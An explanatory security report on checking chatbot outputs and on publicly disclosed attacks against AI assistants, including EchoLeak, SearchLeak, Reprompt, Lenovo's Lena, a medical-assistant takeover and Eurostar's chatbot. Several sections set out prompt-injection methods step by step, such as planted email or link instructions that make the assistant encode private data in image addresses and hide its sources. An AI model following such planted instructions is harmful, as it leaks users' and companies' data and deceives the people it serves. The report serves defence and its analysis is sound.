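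Whether an answer is harmful may also depend on the question. If a customer asks whether she can descale her kettle with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, the answer "Yes, that's fine" is dangerous, but a classifier that receives only those words will not flag it. The retailer could send the question too, but Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the documentation for a plugin that connects Kong's gateway software to Google's safety filter, warns that combining several messages makes the check less accurate. The retailer should test both methods on its own conversations.

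### Checking claims against a document

A grounding check tests whether a company document supports the claims in an answer. A typical check separates the claims, finds the relevant passage for each, and has a model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If the chatbot tells Dana that she has 60 days to return her kettle, the check should find the 30-day limit in the returns policy and block the answer.

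When the software checks an answer against documents, an outdated policy will support an outdated answer, and a stranger's review may support a false claim if the software treats the review as a source. The retailer should therefore check claims about policy only against its own policy documents. The comparison is also difficult when a paraphrase changes one important word, such as "before" to "after", or when an answer is correct but leaves out a condition. No document can confirm a claim such as "I've refunded your order", so the software has to look up the payment record.

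Microsoft's grounding check requires the developer to supply the source documents in a particular format. In March 2025, Microsoft listed the check as a preview that was off by default, so a company should confirm that it is running. Microsoft's overview gives no miss rates for either the grounding check or the personal-data check. A company can estimate these rates by having staff mark the errors in a sample of past answers and running the checks on the same sample.

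If most answers are correct, most of the check's alarms will probably be false, as with input filters. The software can replace the doubtful sentence with a link to the policy instead of sending every flagged answer to staff. The replacement does little harm even when the original answer was right.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a harmful chatbot answer that involved no attacker. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel.

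Moffatt relied on the answer, paid full fare for flights to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within the 90 days. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid CA$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement fare. The tribunal awarded the $650.88 difference in damages, and interest and fees brought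 the total to $812.02.

Business Law Today points out that a tribunal, not a court, made this decision. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear term could have limited its liability.

Exact matching, a personal-data detector and a content classifier would all have let the chatbot's answer through. A grounding check could have caught the error by comparing the claim about past travel with the linked page. A check that measured only similarity of wording might have missed it, since the answer and the page covered the same subject and differed on one condition.

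A fixed template could also have prevented the mistake. With a template, the model only has to recognise that a customer is asking about bereavement fares, and code then sends wording the company has approved. The model may still choose the wrong template, but it can't invent a 90-day allowance.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so the wrong answer may have been scripted. If so, a check designed for generated answers might not have covered it. Companies can keep a chatbot from contradicting their web page by storing each rule once and using that record for both, or by comparing every scripted answer with the policy whenever either changes.

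### When the customer reads before the check finishes

Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the words as the model generates them. This makes the chatbot feel faster, but a customer may read a mistake before the check finds it. The software can hold the text back until it passes the check (blocking mode) or display it immediately and check it in the background (asynchronous mode).

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes for Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes them for Azure OpenAI. The blocking mode is the default for both services.

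| Service and mode | What the customer can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, synchronous (blocking) | Only text that has passed the check | Some delay |
| AWS, asynchronous | Text that the check has not yet reached | No masking of sensitive information |
| Microsoft, default (blocking) | Only text that has passed the check | Text appears in chunks instead of word by word |
| Microsoft, asynchronous | Text that the check has not yet reached | A warning can come about 1,000 characters late |

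A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, longer than many support answers, so the customer could read the whole reply before the warning arrived. Microsoft recommends blocking mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools, where the application can remove text after displaying it. A customer can still remember a false refund promise after it is removed from the screen, and may have taken a screenshot.

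According to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, Model Armor's buffered mode checks all the chunks of text together, up to a length limit, while its real-time mode checks each chunk as it arrives and has no length limit. These modes determine how the service examines the text, but the developer still has to make the chatbot wait for the result. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list streaming checks as a preview feature introduced on May 12, 2026.

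Blocking mode may still check only part of an answer at a time. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters between checks for its agents. If a check examines each chunk alone, it can miss data that runs from one chunk into the next. For a string of *L* characters at a random position in text divided into chunks of *N* characters, where *L* is no greater than *N*, the chance that a boundary splits it is

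(*L* − 1) / *N*.

A 16-digit card number with three spaces has 19 characters, so 50-character chunks would split it 36% of the time and 500-character chunks 3.6% of the time. The software can catch a split number by holding back the last 18 characters of each chunk and checking them again with the next chunk.

Overlap between segments helps less when a check depends on meaning. "You can return the kettle within 60 days" might be correct if the next sentence limits it to faulty kettles, so a check needs both sentences to judge the claim. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) studies filters on incoming messages, but concludes that any filter has a structural weakness if it scores segments independently and compares those scores with a threshold. Grounding checks should therefore wait for the complete answer.

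The delay from checking a whole answer before displaying it is often tolerable. If the model generates 60 tokens a second, a 150-token answer takes two and a half seconds, and the widget can display a typing indicator in the meantime. Email doesn't need streaming, because the customer receives the whole message at once. On the website, the retailer could stream general advice about kettles but hold back any answer that mentions money, policy or a customer's records until it has been checked.

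### Checking every answer and request

A check must also cover everything the chatbot sends. *Reprompt*, published by the security company Varonis in January 2026, describes a fault in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. A link to Microsoft's website could open Copilot with a message already filled in, and Copilot would act on it as if the user had typed it. An attacker could use the message to make Copilot request web addresses containing the user's personal information.

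Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from these addresses, but it covered only the first web request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase from the first request but let it through in the second. Varonis thinks Microsoft probably limited the check to improve performance. The attacker's server could reply with more instructions based on the data it had already received, so the original link did not show what information the attacker would take. The exchange could continue even after the user closed the chat.

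According to The Next Web, Microsoft learned of the fault in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. The Hacker News confirms that it did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. But enterprise chatbots can easily contain the same mistake if the developer checks ordinary answers but forgets retries, regenerated answers or web requests. Varonis recommends keeping safeguards in place through repeated actions and follow-up requests. In *CoSnitch*, updated in August 2026, Varonis reported another fault in Copilot Personal that could leak data after one click.

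Some products also check less than a company may expect. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a plugin that checks only incoming messages unless the developer turns on output checking. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* lists content that its gateway does not send to the filter, including some kinds of agent traffic and error responses. Microsoft's content filtering doesn't cover audio models, so a company with a phone line should find out whether anything checks its spoken answers.

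A check may also produce a result that nothing acts on. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes a gateway that checks a streamed answer after it has finished and reports the result without blocking anything, so the developer has to write any code that acts on it. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data.

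The retailer can reduce these gaps by putting the check in the one piece of code that every outgoing message and request must pass through. If this code gets no result from the filter, it should send a fixed apology or pass the customer to a human agent. This makes the chatbot less available when the filter is down, although it can still send approved templates. Developers can test this setup by making the chatbot produce a harmless marker phrase on every channel and confirming that the check stops it each time.

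### How text becomes active content

An answer that passes all these checks may still be unsafe to display. Web pages are written in HTML, which is text containing tags that make the browser bold a word, load an image or run a program. If the retailer's widget inserts the model's answer into the page as HTML, the browser treats any tags in the answer as part of the page. Text from an outsider can then run as a program in someone else's browser, which is called cross-site scripting.

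Such a program has the same permissions as the shop's page, so while Dana is signed in, it could read her order history or change her delivery address. The program might come from a planted review that the chatbot retrieved and repeated. If a customer makes the chatbot print code in his own conversation, the code runs only in his own browser unless the shop displays the conversation to someone else.

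An attacker can also take data without running any code. Browsers usually load an image as soon as they display the text around it. They do this by sending the image's address to a server, and that address can contain extra text. If a planted instruction makes the model put Dana's order details in the address, the server's owner can read them in its log. Dana doesn't have to click anything, and the image may be too small for her to notice.

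Link previews create a similar risk in messaging apps. When a message contains a link, an app such as Slack may fetch the page to show its title and a picture. The request sends the linked site the full address, including any data in it. This can happen without the reader opening the link, and a safeguard in their browser won't prevent it because the platform's server makes the request.

### What each display safeguard leaves open

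The simplest protection against active content is HTML encoding, which replaces the characters that begin and end tags with codes that display those characters. The browser then shows a tag as text instead of acting on it. Encoding is very dependable for plain text, but link addresses need different treatment because some kinds can run code. Encoding also removes the bold type, lists and links that make an answer easy to read, so developers often convert the model's Markdown into HTML and need another safeguard for the result.

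A sanitiser removes active content from that HTML. It should allow only a short list of tags, such as those for paragraphs and bold type, and delete the rest. A list of forbidden tags is riskier because it may omit a dangerous tag. The sanitiser must run after the last step that changes the text, because a later step could create new tags. It may still permit an image that contains no code but has private data in its address.

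A link allowlist permits links and images only from named websites. An approved site can still be unsafe if it redirects visitors elsewhere, fetches other addresses on request or lets strangers post pages. It is safer to have the model choose from a numbered list of the company's pages and have program code insert the address, so the model can't add anything to the address.

Even fixed addresses can leak information if an attacker can see which ones the chatbot opens. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that gave it a ready-made address for each letter and digit, so that the order in which it opened them spelled out the data. Each choice among *k* addresses can carry up to log₂ *k* bits of information. An allowlist should therefore contain only sites whose logs the company trusts, and the chatbot should not add addresses it finds in emails or reviews to the list.

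A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules, sent by a web server with a page, that limits where the browser can load scripts, images and other material from. It can block a dangerous script that the sanitiser missed. The browser enforces the rules deterministically, but they are only as strict as the company makes them. Many shops allow scripts from advertising and analytics firms, and an attacker could exploit any of these. A CSP for images and scripts also doesn't stop Dana from clicking an ordinary link, and the shop's policy has no effect in Slack or an email program.

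On channels such as Slack and email, the company can disable link previews and automatic image loading. Slack lets the software that posts a message turn off that message's link previews, and a plain-text email has no images to load. But the links remain, and a colleague may click one or copy it into another app that creates a preview. Some email security systems also open links to inspect them.

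Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how gaps in two of these safeguards exposed data in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, the business product that the earlier fault had not affected. The victim again had to click a link that opened Copilot with a prefilled message. Microsoft converted HTML in Copilot's answers into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. While the answer was streaming, the browser rendered it as HTML and requested an image whose address contained the title of one of the victim's emails.

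The page's CSP should have prevented the image request from reaching an attacker, but it allowed images from Bing, which had a feature that fetched an image from any address supplied to it. The browser therefore sent the request to Bing, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the fault and rated it critical. The Next Web gives the fault's standard severity score as 6.5 out of 10, because the victim had to click. It places the fault in the same class as EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot fault that needed no click. Varonis recommends checking the allowlist for sites that fetch user-supplied addresses, and making the text safe when it is displayed. The retailer would therefore need to sanitise every partial version of a streamed answer, or show plain text until the answer is complete.

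### The staff console

The same transcript can be more dangerous on an employee's screen than on the customer's. When the chatbot passes a case to a human agent, the agent opens the transcript in a staff console, which may give access to every customer's orders. If the console displays the transcript as HTML, code written by a customer runs with the employee's permissions. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on Lenovo's support chatbot in 2025.

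This fault is easy to overlook because different teams often build the chat widget and the console. The console's developers may trust the transcript because it comes from the company's own database. But storing text doesn't make it safe, so the console should encode or sanitise it even if the widget already has. This applies to the customer's messages, the chatbot's answers, file names and the customer's chosen display name.

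The console rarely needs the formatting that makes a customer's chat attractive, so the retailer can display transcripts there as plain text, show link addresses in full and block all remote images. If staff need to see a photograph of a cracked kettle, the retailer's server can store a copy and display that. The console's CSP can also be stricter than the public website's, because the console doesn't need advertising scripts.

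The retailer can limit the damage from malicious code that still gets through. It can keep the employee's session token in a cookie that scripts can't read, so the code can't copy the token and use it elsewhere. But the code could still send requests from the open page, so large refunds and bulk exports should require fresh approval on another device. Displaying transcripts in an isolated frame on a separate web domain also makes it harder for code in them to reach the rest of the console.

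Text that contains no code can still deceive an employee. The Hacker News describes Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack on coding assistants that exploits people's trust in confirmation prompts. Similarly, a customer could send a support message that looks like a company notice saying a manager has approved his refund. The support console should keep its own notices and approval buttons outside the transcript and take refund details from the payment system.

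Exports need the same care. The Hacker News also lists CellShock, a fault in Claude for Excel that could let planted instructions create formulas that sent data out of a user's spreadsheet. If the retailer exports transcripts for a weekly report, the software should mark every cell as text. Otherwise, a customer's message that begins like a formula may run when a manager opens the file.

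## Incidents in which several weaknesses combined

When code in a support transcript runs in an employee's browser, more than one safeguard has usually failed. The model wrote something the developer never intended, the software stored it, and the staff console displayed it without making it safe. Each fault may look minor to the team responsible for it. Such faults can combine in three ways, and each combination needs a different kind of fix.

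In some attacks, each step depends on the one before. Blocking any step stops the attack, so the company can start with the most dependable fix. The security firm Quarkslab gained access to an administrator's account in a medical chatbot it was testing by combining three weaknesses: unsafe display of content, a readable session cookie and a missing check on who could open a conversation.

One failure can also break an assumption that another safeguard depends on. Eurostar's chatbot checked only the newest message. This would have been enough if earlier messages had stayed unchanged after passing the same check, but users could edit them. A more accurate check on the newest message would not have helped, because the fault was in how the system stored the conversation.

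Several safeguards may all miss an attack when each checks only one part of it and that part looks harmless. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, one safeguard checked the incoming email, another the links in the answer, and a third the address of an image. None of them covered the whole path from the attacker's email, through the company's data, to the attacker's server.

### From Lenovo's chat window to a support agent's browser

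Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on Lena, the GPT-4-based customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website. The researchers sent a single message of about 400 characters that asked an ordinary question about a laptop and then requested an answer that included HTML. Lena's answer contained HTML with code that sent the browser's session cookies, which keep a user signed in, to the researchers' server.

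At first the code ran only in the researchers' own browser. But Lenovo's server had saved the answer, including the code, in the conversation history. When a customer asked for a human agent, the agent opened that history, and the agent's browser ran the code too. *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) reports that the flaw let the researchers hijack live session cookies from support agents.

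The handover turned a harmless trick into a serious fault because it carried text influenced by an anonymous visitor into a signed-in employee's session.

The researchers showed that they could steal cookies. According to Cybernews, an intruder could have used an agent's cookie to enter the support system without a password, read active chats and possibly see past ones, but the article doesn't describe the researchers doing this. They also thought it might be possible to run system commands and install backdoors on Lenovo's network, but did not try. That would probably have required another fault, because browsers normally keep a page's scripts away from the rest of the computer. It would have been much easier to record what an agent typed into the console or change what the agent saw there.

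Lenovo fixed the flaw and said the researchers' report had let it do so without putting customers at risk. Nobody has reported that criminals used the flaw first.

Encoding transcripts in the console would have stopped the attack from reaching the agent, whatever Lena had written. Hiding the session cookie from scripts would have prevented only the cookie theft. CX Today mentions a similar fault, since patched, in Yellow.ai's chatbot. Researchers had got the chatbot to produce code that could have stolen session cookies.

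### Administrator takeover in a medical assistant

Quarkslab found a longer chain during a red-team exercise, in which a customer hired testers to try to break into its production system. To protect the customer, Quarkslab demonstrated the attack publicly on a mock-up, an imaginary medical assistant with its own patient database. It also had to use a different model because the original was no longer available. Readers can therefore follow the logic of the attack but can't check how the original system behaved.

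The testers started with an ordinary account. The application did not limit how many messages they could send, so they used an automated tool to try a large set of prompts and looked for unusual replies.

In one reply, the chatbot displayed an image that the testers had asked for. An attacker who persuaded a patient to submit a prepared prompt could have used the image's address to extract a summary of that patient's medical records. The testers considered this finding useful but kept looking for a more serious flaw.

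The testers next got the assistant to include a script in its answer. The script ran because the page treated the answer as HTML and lacked an adequate content security policy. It affected only the testers' own conversation, which makes the fault self-XSS, cross-site scripting that users can inflict only on themselves.

The application kept the user's session token in a cookie that lacked three standard protections, including the one that stops scripts from reading a cookie. The script could therefore read the token and send it elsewhere, but at this stage the testers could steal only their own tokens.

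The testers still had to get the script into someone else's browser. The application had no button for sharing a conversation, but each conversation had a predictable web address. The server delivered the conversation to any signed-in user who requested that address, without checking who owned it. The testers could therefore put the script in one of their own conversations and send the link to an administrator. When the administrator opened the link, the script sent the administrator's token to the testers, which gave them control of the platform.

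According to Quarkslab, one click by an administrator was enough to take over the customer's platform. The testers had permission, and Quarkslab doesn't report any earlier misuse by criminals.

Several repairs would each have stopped this takeover, but they would have left different risks behind:

| Repair | How it breaks the chain | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Encode every answer | The browser shows the script as text | Users can still open other people's conversations |
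| Hide the cookie from scripts | The script can't copy the token | The script can still act from the administrator's open page |
| Check who owns a conversation | The server refuses to show it to an unauthorised user | An administrator who is entitled to review it still runs the script |

Quarkslab considers encoding and validating the model's answers the most important fix, because this removes the script at its source. The missing ownership check was serious on its own, although Quarkslab describes the individual weaknesses as modest. In a medical application, it could expose one patient's conversations to another without involving the model.

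### Eurostar's chatbot

In 2025, Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tested Eurostar's public chatbot under the train operator's programme for reporting security faults. According to CX Today, the browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every turn, but the server verified only the latest message. Donald could write something harmless in the latest message and put his real instructions in an earlier one. The altered message then reached the model as trusted context, and the chatbot revealed its system prompt and the name of its model.

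This failure also made the way the widget displayed answers unsafe. Eurostar had instructed the model to write HTML so that it could link to help articles, and the widget displayed that HTML without sanitising it. This was safe only while the model wrote just the intended links. Once Donald could steer the model, he could make it include other page code in its answers. He used harmless examples, and the code ran only in his own chat window.

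Donald also found a possible route to other users. The server accepted almost any text as a conversation or message ID, and he thought this might allow code from one chat to reappear in another, but he did not test this. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Pen Test Partners did not try to access other people's conversations or personal data.

No customers are known to have been harmed. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems, and that a login protected all customer data.

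Accounts differ on how thoroughly Eurostar repaired the faults. According to CX Today, Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing its findings. But SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald as still not knowing whether the company had fully fixed every issue. Pen Test Partners had first reported the faults on June 11, 2025, and received no answer. When the firm followed up through LinkedIn, Eurostar had no record of the report because it had since outsourced the process for receiving such reports. At one point, a Eurostar security executive suggested that the firm's persistence could look like blackmail. Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email.

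Keeping the conversation on the server would have stopped the chained attack that Donald demonstrated, because the guardrail would have checked every user message before it entered the history. But a customer might still have found an ordinary message that led the model to write code, so Eurostar also needed to sanitise the answers to protect the browser regardless of what the model wrote.

### The dispute over Eurostar

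Some security practitioners objected that most of these findings were not vulnerabilities. They reserve the word for faults that let an attacker cross a security boundary, for instance by reading another customer's messages or changing a booking. Donald did neither, and getting past the guardrail only changed the text he got from a chatbot with no tools or private data. The system prompt was not obviously worth protecting either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs.

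The objection also applies to the code in the chat window. Bug bounty programmes often exclude self-XSS because attackers gain little by running code in their own browsers. The weak handling of conversation IDs might have been more serious, but Donald had not shown that one user's chat could reach another. The critics agreed that Eurostar should stop displaying unsanitised HTML and that the other recommended fixes were good practice.

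This assessment is fair for the chatbot as it was in 2025. The most likely loss was that somebody would use the model for unrelated work at Eurostar's expense. Calling the findings a danger to customer data would have exaggerated them, and Pen Test Partners itself said the attack had not exposed other users' data.

Donald replies that the same flaws become more serious once the chatbot can handle personal data or account details. SiliconANGLE reports the same warning about bookings. The other cases support him. At Lenovo, code from the attacker's own chat reached an employee because the chatbot could hand the conversation over to a human agent. In the medical assistant, a missing ownership check let a self-XSS attack reach an administrator. In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's weak account linking became far more dangerous after the company put powerful AI agents behind it.

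The critics are right about how urgently Eurostar had to act, but that doesn't justify leaving the faults in place when it adds new features. The team that later connects the booking system may never read an old report marked "low severity". A company can reduce this risk by recording why it rated a finding low. If the reason is "no customer data and no staff access to transcripts", the company should reopen the finding as soon as either changes.

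### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email people who do. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs extracted data from Copilot with one email from outside the company.

The attack got past three safeguards, each of which examined a different part of it:

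| Safeguard | What it examined | Why it let the attack through |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The incoming email | The instructions read as if they were meant for a human recipient |
| Link removal | Copilot's answer | The address was in a valid form of Markdown that the filter did not recognise |
| Content security policy | The address of an image | The address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service on the allowlist |

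The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it. To make retrieval more likely, Aim Labs wrote it as a long message with sections on many common workplace subjects, so that different passages could match different questions. Aim Labs did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but the approach succeeded in its tests.

When an employee then asked Copilot about one of those subjects, the email's instructions entered the context alongside the company's own information. They made Copilot pick out sensitive data and include it in the address of an image. The employee's browser automatically requested the image through the Teams service, which fetched the outside address and so delivered the data to Aim Labs' server. Another instruction in the email stopped Copilot from citing it, so the employee had little chance of noticing that the email had affected the answer.

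Ravia calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. An earlier version, which used Microsoft's document-sharing service SharePoint, also required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version did not require that step.

Improving the classifier would have been difficult because a manager might send a legitimate email asking a colleague to find confidential information. The exchange was suspicious because Copilot used information from inside the company to answer a request from outside it. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and argues that defenders need categories this specific. In ordinary software, engineers distinguished stack overflows from the broader class of buffer overflows and developed a specific protection against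 them. Aim Labs has likewise developed a guardrail against scope violations, though the article gives no test results for it.

Aim Labs demonstrated the leak on Copilot itself. The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat history, retrieved files and details such as the names of the user and organisation. It could not reach everything the employee could open, because Copilot retrieves only some of that material for each question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim Labs informed Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

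Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. Researchers carried out the attack, so the case shows that it was practical but isn't evidence that criminals had used it.

### Which repair would have stopped EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral also compare eight possible defences with the steps of the attack, but they ran no experiments. They expect four of the defences to stop the automatic leak: a strict content security policy, an address allowlist, human review of external content, and a proxy that loads only images whose addresses the company has signed.

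The paper is inconsistent about the value of separating sources. Its comparison indicates that using only internal sources by default would not stop the automatic leak, but elsewhere it states that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is more convincing, as long as program code enforces the rule. If the email never enters the context, the model can't follow the instructions in it, and the later safeguards have nothing to block.

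Blocking the Teams service would have stopped only the fully automatic version of the attack. An attacker could still have tried the SharePoint version, or put the data in a link and waited for the employee to click it. Recognising the other forms of Markdown would have closed those routes too, but only until someone found another form that the filter missed.

Separating sources makes Copilot less useful. For example, an employee who wants to know whether a supplier's latest email agrees with the company's contract needs Copilot to read both documents. Reddy and Gujral would allow external content when the user explicitly asks for it. Copilot could then include only the email and contract the employee names in its context, and display the answer without images or working links.

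### SearchLeak, a year later

Varonis published its account of SearchLeak on June 15, 2026, about a year after EchoLeak became public. The account presents SearchLeak as a successor to Reprompt, the fault in Microsoft's consumer Copilot, and doesn't mention EchoLeak. But SearchLeak's later steps are very similar to EchoLeak's. In both attacks, Copilot wrote an image address containing company data, the software that should have neutralised the image failed, and an approved Microsoft service carried the data to an outsider.

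Teams forwarded the data in EchoLeak, while Bing forwarded it in SearchLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. It isn't known whether the Bing feature would have forwarded data then, but a review of every approved service after EchoLeak might have revealed the problem before Varonis found it.

EchoLeak's instructions arrived in an outsider's email, while SearchLeak's were in the link that the victim clicked. Separating outside emails from internal documents would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions appeared to come from the user. The output filter in EchoLeak did not recognise the address, while the one in SearchLeak acted too late.

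SearchLeak relied on the instructions in the link, the late clean-up of the answer, and Bing's forwarding. Varonis explains that the attack would have failed if any one of these had been missing. Making the text safe before the browser displayed any of it would therefore have stopped the attack.

Varonis points out that email titles can contain sign-in codes, so stealing even a title could help an attacker take over an account elsewhere. It also says the same method could have reached meeting details and private files, which is plausible because Copilot searched with all of the victim's permissions. However, the report doesn't describe those thefts or an account takeover step by step. Microsoft's notice about the fault, *CVE-2026-42824*, records no exploitation.

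### Comparing the cases

The next table shows what failed in the prompt, the channel and the output. "Prompt" includes checks on text before the model reads it, and "channel" includes controls on whose text can enter a session and who can open the session.

| Case | Prompt failure | Channel failure | Output failure | One repair that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo's Lena | The model followed a customer's request to write code | The handover took the answer into an employee's session | The agent's browser ran the code | Encode transcripts in the console |
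| Medical assistant | The model repeated a script from a user's message | Any signed-in user could open any conversation | The page ran the script | Encode every answer |
| Eurostar | Altered history steered the model | The server verified only the latest message | The widget displayed unsanitised HTML | Keep the history on the server |
| EchoLeak | The classifier missed the instructions | An outsider's email entered the context with internal data | Link removal and the content security policy let data out | Keep outsiders' emails out of answers that use internal data |
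| SearchLeak | Copilot followed instructions in a link | The software treated the link's text as the user's own | The browser requested an image before the clean-up, and Bing forwarded the data | Make text safe before displaying it |

All five cases include an output failure, although improper output handling fell to tenth place in OWASP's 2026 list. This doesn't mean OWASP ranked it too low, because security firms have long found scripts and images that leak data in web applications and are likely to look for the same faults in chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund terms may do more harm but is less likely to appear in a security report.

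These are also cases that somebody chose to publish because the result was striking. A tester who gets past an injection filter and then finds that the server blocks every harmful action has much less to write about. Most of the accounts come from firms that sell security products or testing, which have a further reason to emphasise what might have happened. The cases show how safeguards can fail together, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Kaya and colleagues could count unverified histories because they examined a defined set of plugins, but nobody seems to have counted complete attack chains in a similar way.

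Even for Copilot, the well-known cases are only some of the faults. Five further entries from January to May 2026, including STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026), describe flaws that could disclose information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. None had a known attack. Three, including the one in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), required no user action, which made them easier to exploit than SearchLeak in that respect. The public summaries describe each flaw in one sentence, which is too little to tell whether an attacker would have needed one weakness or several.

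## How much protection each added layer gives

EchoLeak got past three safeguards, though a company might reasonably expect three to be much safer than one. The added protection depends mainly on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks.

### Independent and shared misses

Suppose the retailer puts three checks between a customer's message and the refund tool, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack that gets past one check still has only a 10% chance of getting past the next. The share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

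Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and 5% of attacks defeat all three for a shared reason, such as using a language that none of them handles well. Each check then misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, and if those misses are independent, hardly any of these attacks get past all three. About 5% of attacks therefore get through, 50 times the 0.1% that would get through if all misses were independent. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10% of attacks in both cases.

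In general, if each of *k* checks misses a share *m* of attacks, and a share *s* defeats them all for a shared reason, the share that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))^*k*,

provided the remaining misses are independent. Adding checks shrinks the second term quickly but does nothing to *s*. The table shows the result when each check misses 10%.

| Number of checks | No shared failures | 1% shared | 5% shared |
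|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If 5% of attacks get past every check, the third check makes almost no difference. The retailer would gain more from finding out what those attacks have in common. The cause may lie outside the checks, for instance if the model reads hidden email text that none of the filters receives.

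Extra checks also add false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate messages will together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent.

A refund limit in program code doesn't fit this arithmetic, because it caps the loss without trying to recognise attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

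1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance. The retailer's total risk is the same whether one person tries 1,000 times or 1,000 people try once each.

Limiting attempts can help as much as adding a good filter. If a retailer stops an attacker after ten attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance falls to about 1%. The limit depends on how well the retailer can recognise the same person across accounts, since someone with 100 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts.

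Real attempts are rarely independent. A pattern rule that blocks a message once will block the same message every time. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Companies often use one language model to check another, sometimes from a different provider, hoping the two will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several large sets of answers. In one set, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

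Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct.

This is only indirect evidence about security checks, because the questions tested knowledge. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, and it doesn't measure how often that happens. A check that can only allow or block a message misses an attack by allowing it, so two checks that miss the same attack always agree. The retailer needs to know how many attacks both checks miss.

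In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the protection from each added layer on 560 proposed agent actions that a safeguard should block. Four language models and a set of 174 pattern rules each checked these actions.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both if independent | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
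| Pattern rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If *P* is the share of attacks that gets past every check and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

ln *P* / ln *g*.

The two judges together were worth about 1.3 independent layers, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. All four judges together were worth fewer than two. Using a judge from another company gave no clear advantage, but a single judge combined with the pattern rules was worth about two layers.

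The rules probably complement the judges because they match characters rather than interpret the action. However, too few actions got past both kinds of check for Yang to establish that the rules and the judges miss attacks independently. Nobody adapted the attacks to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

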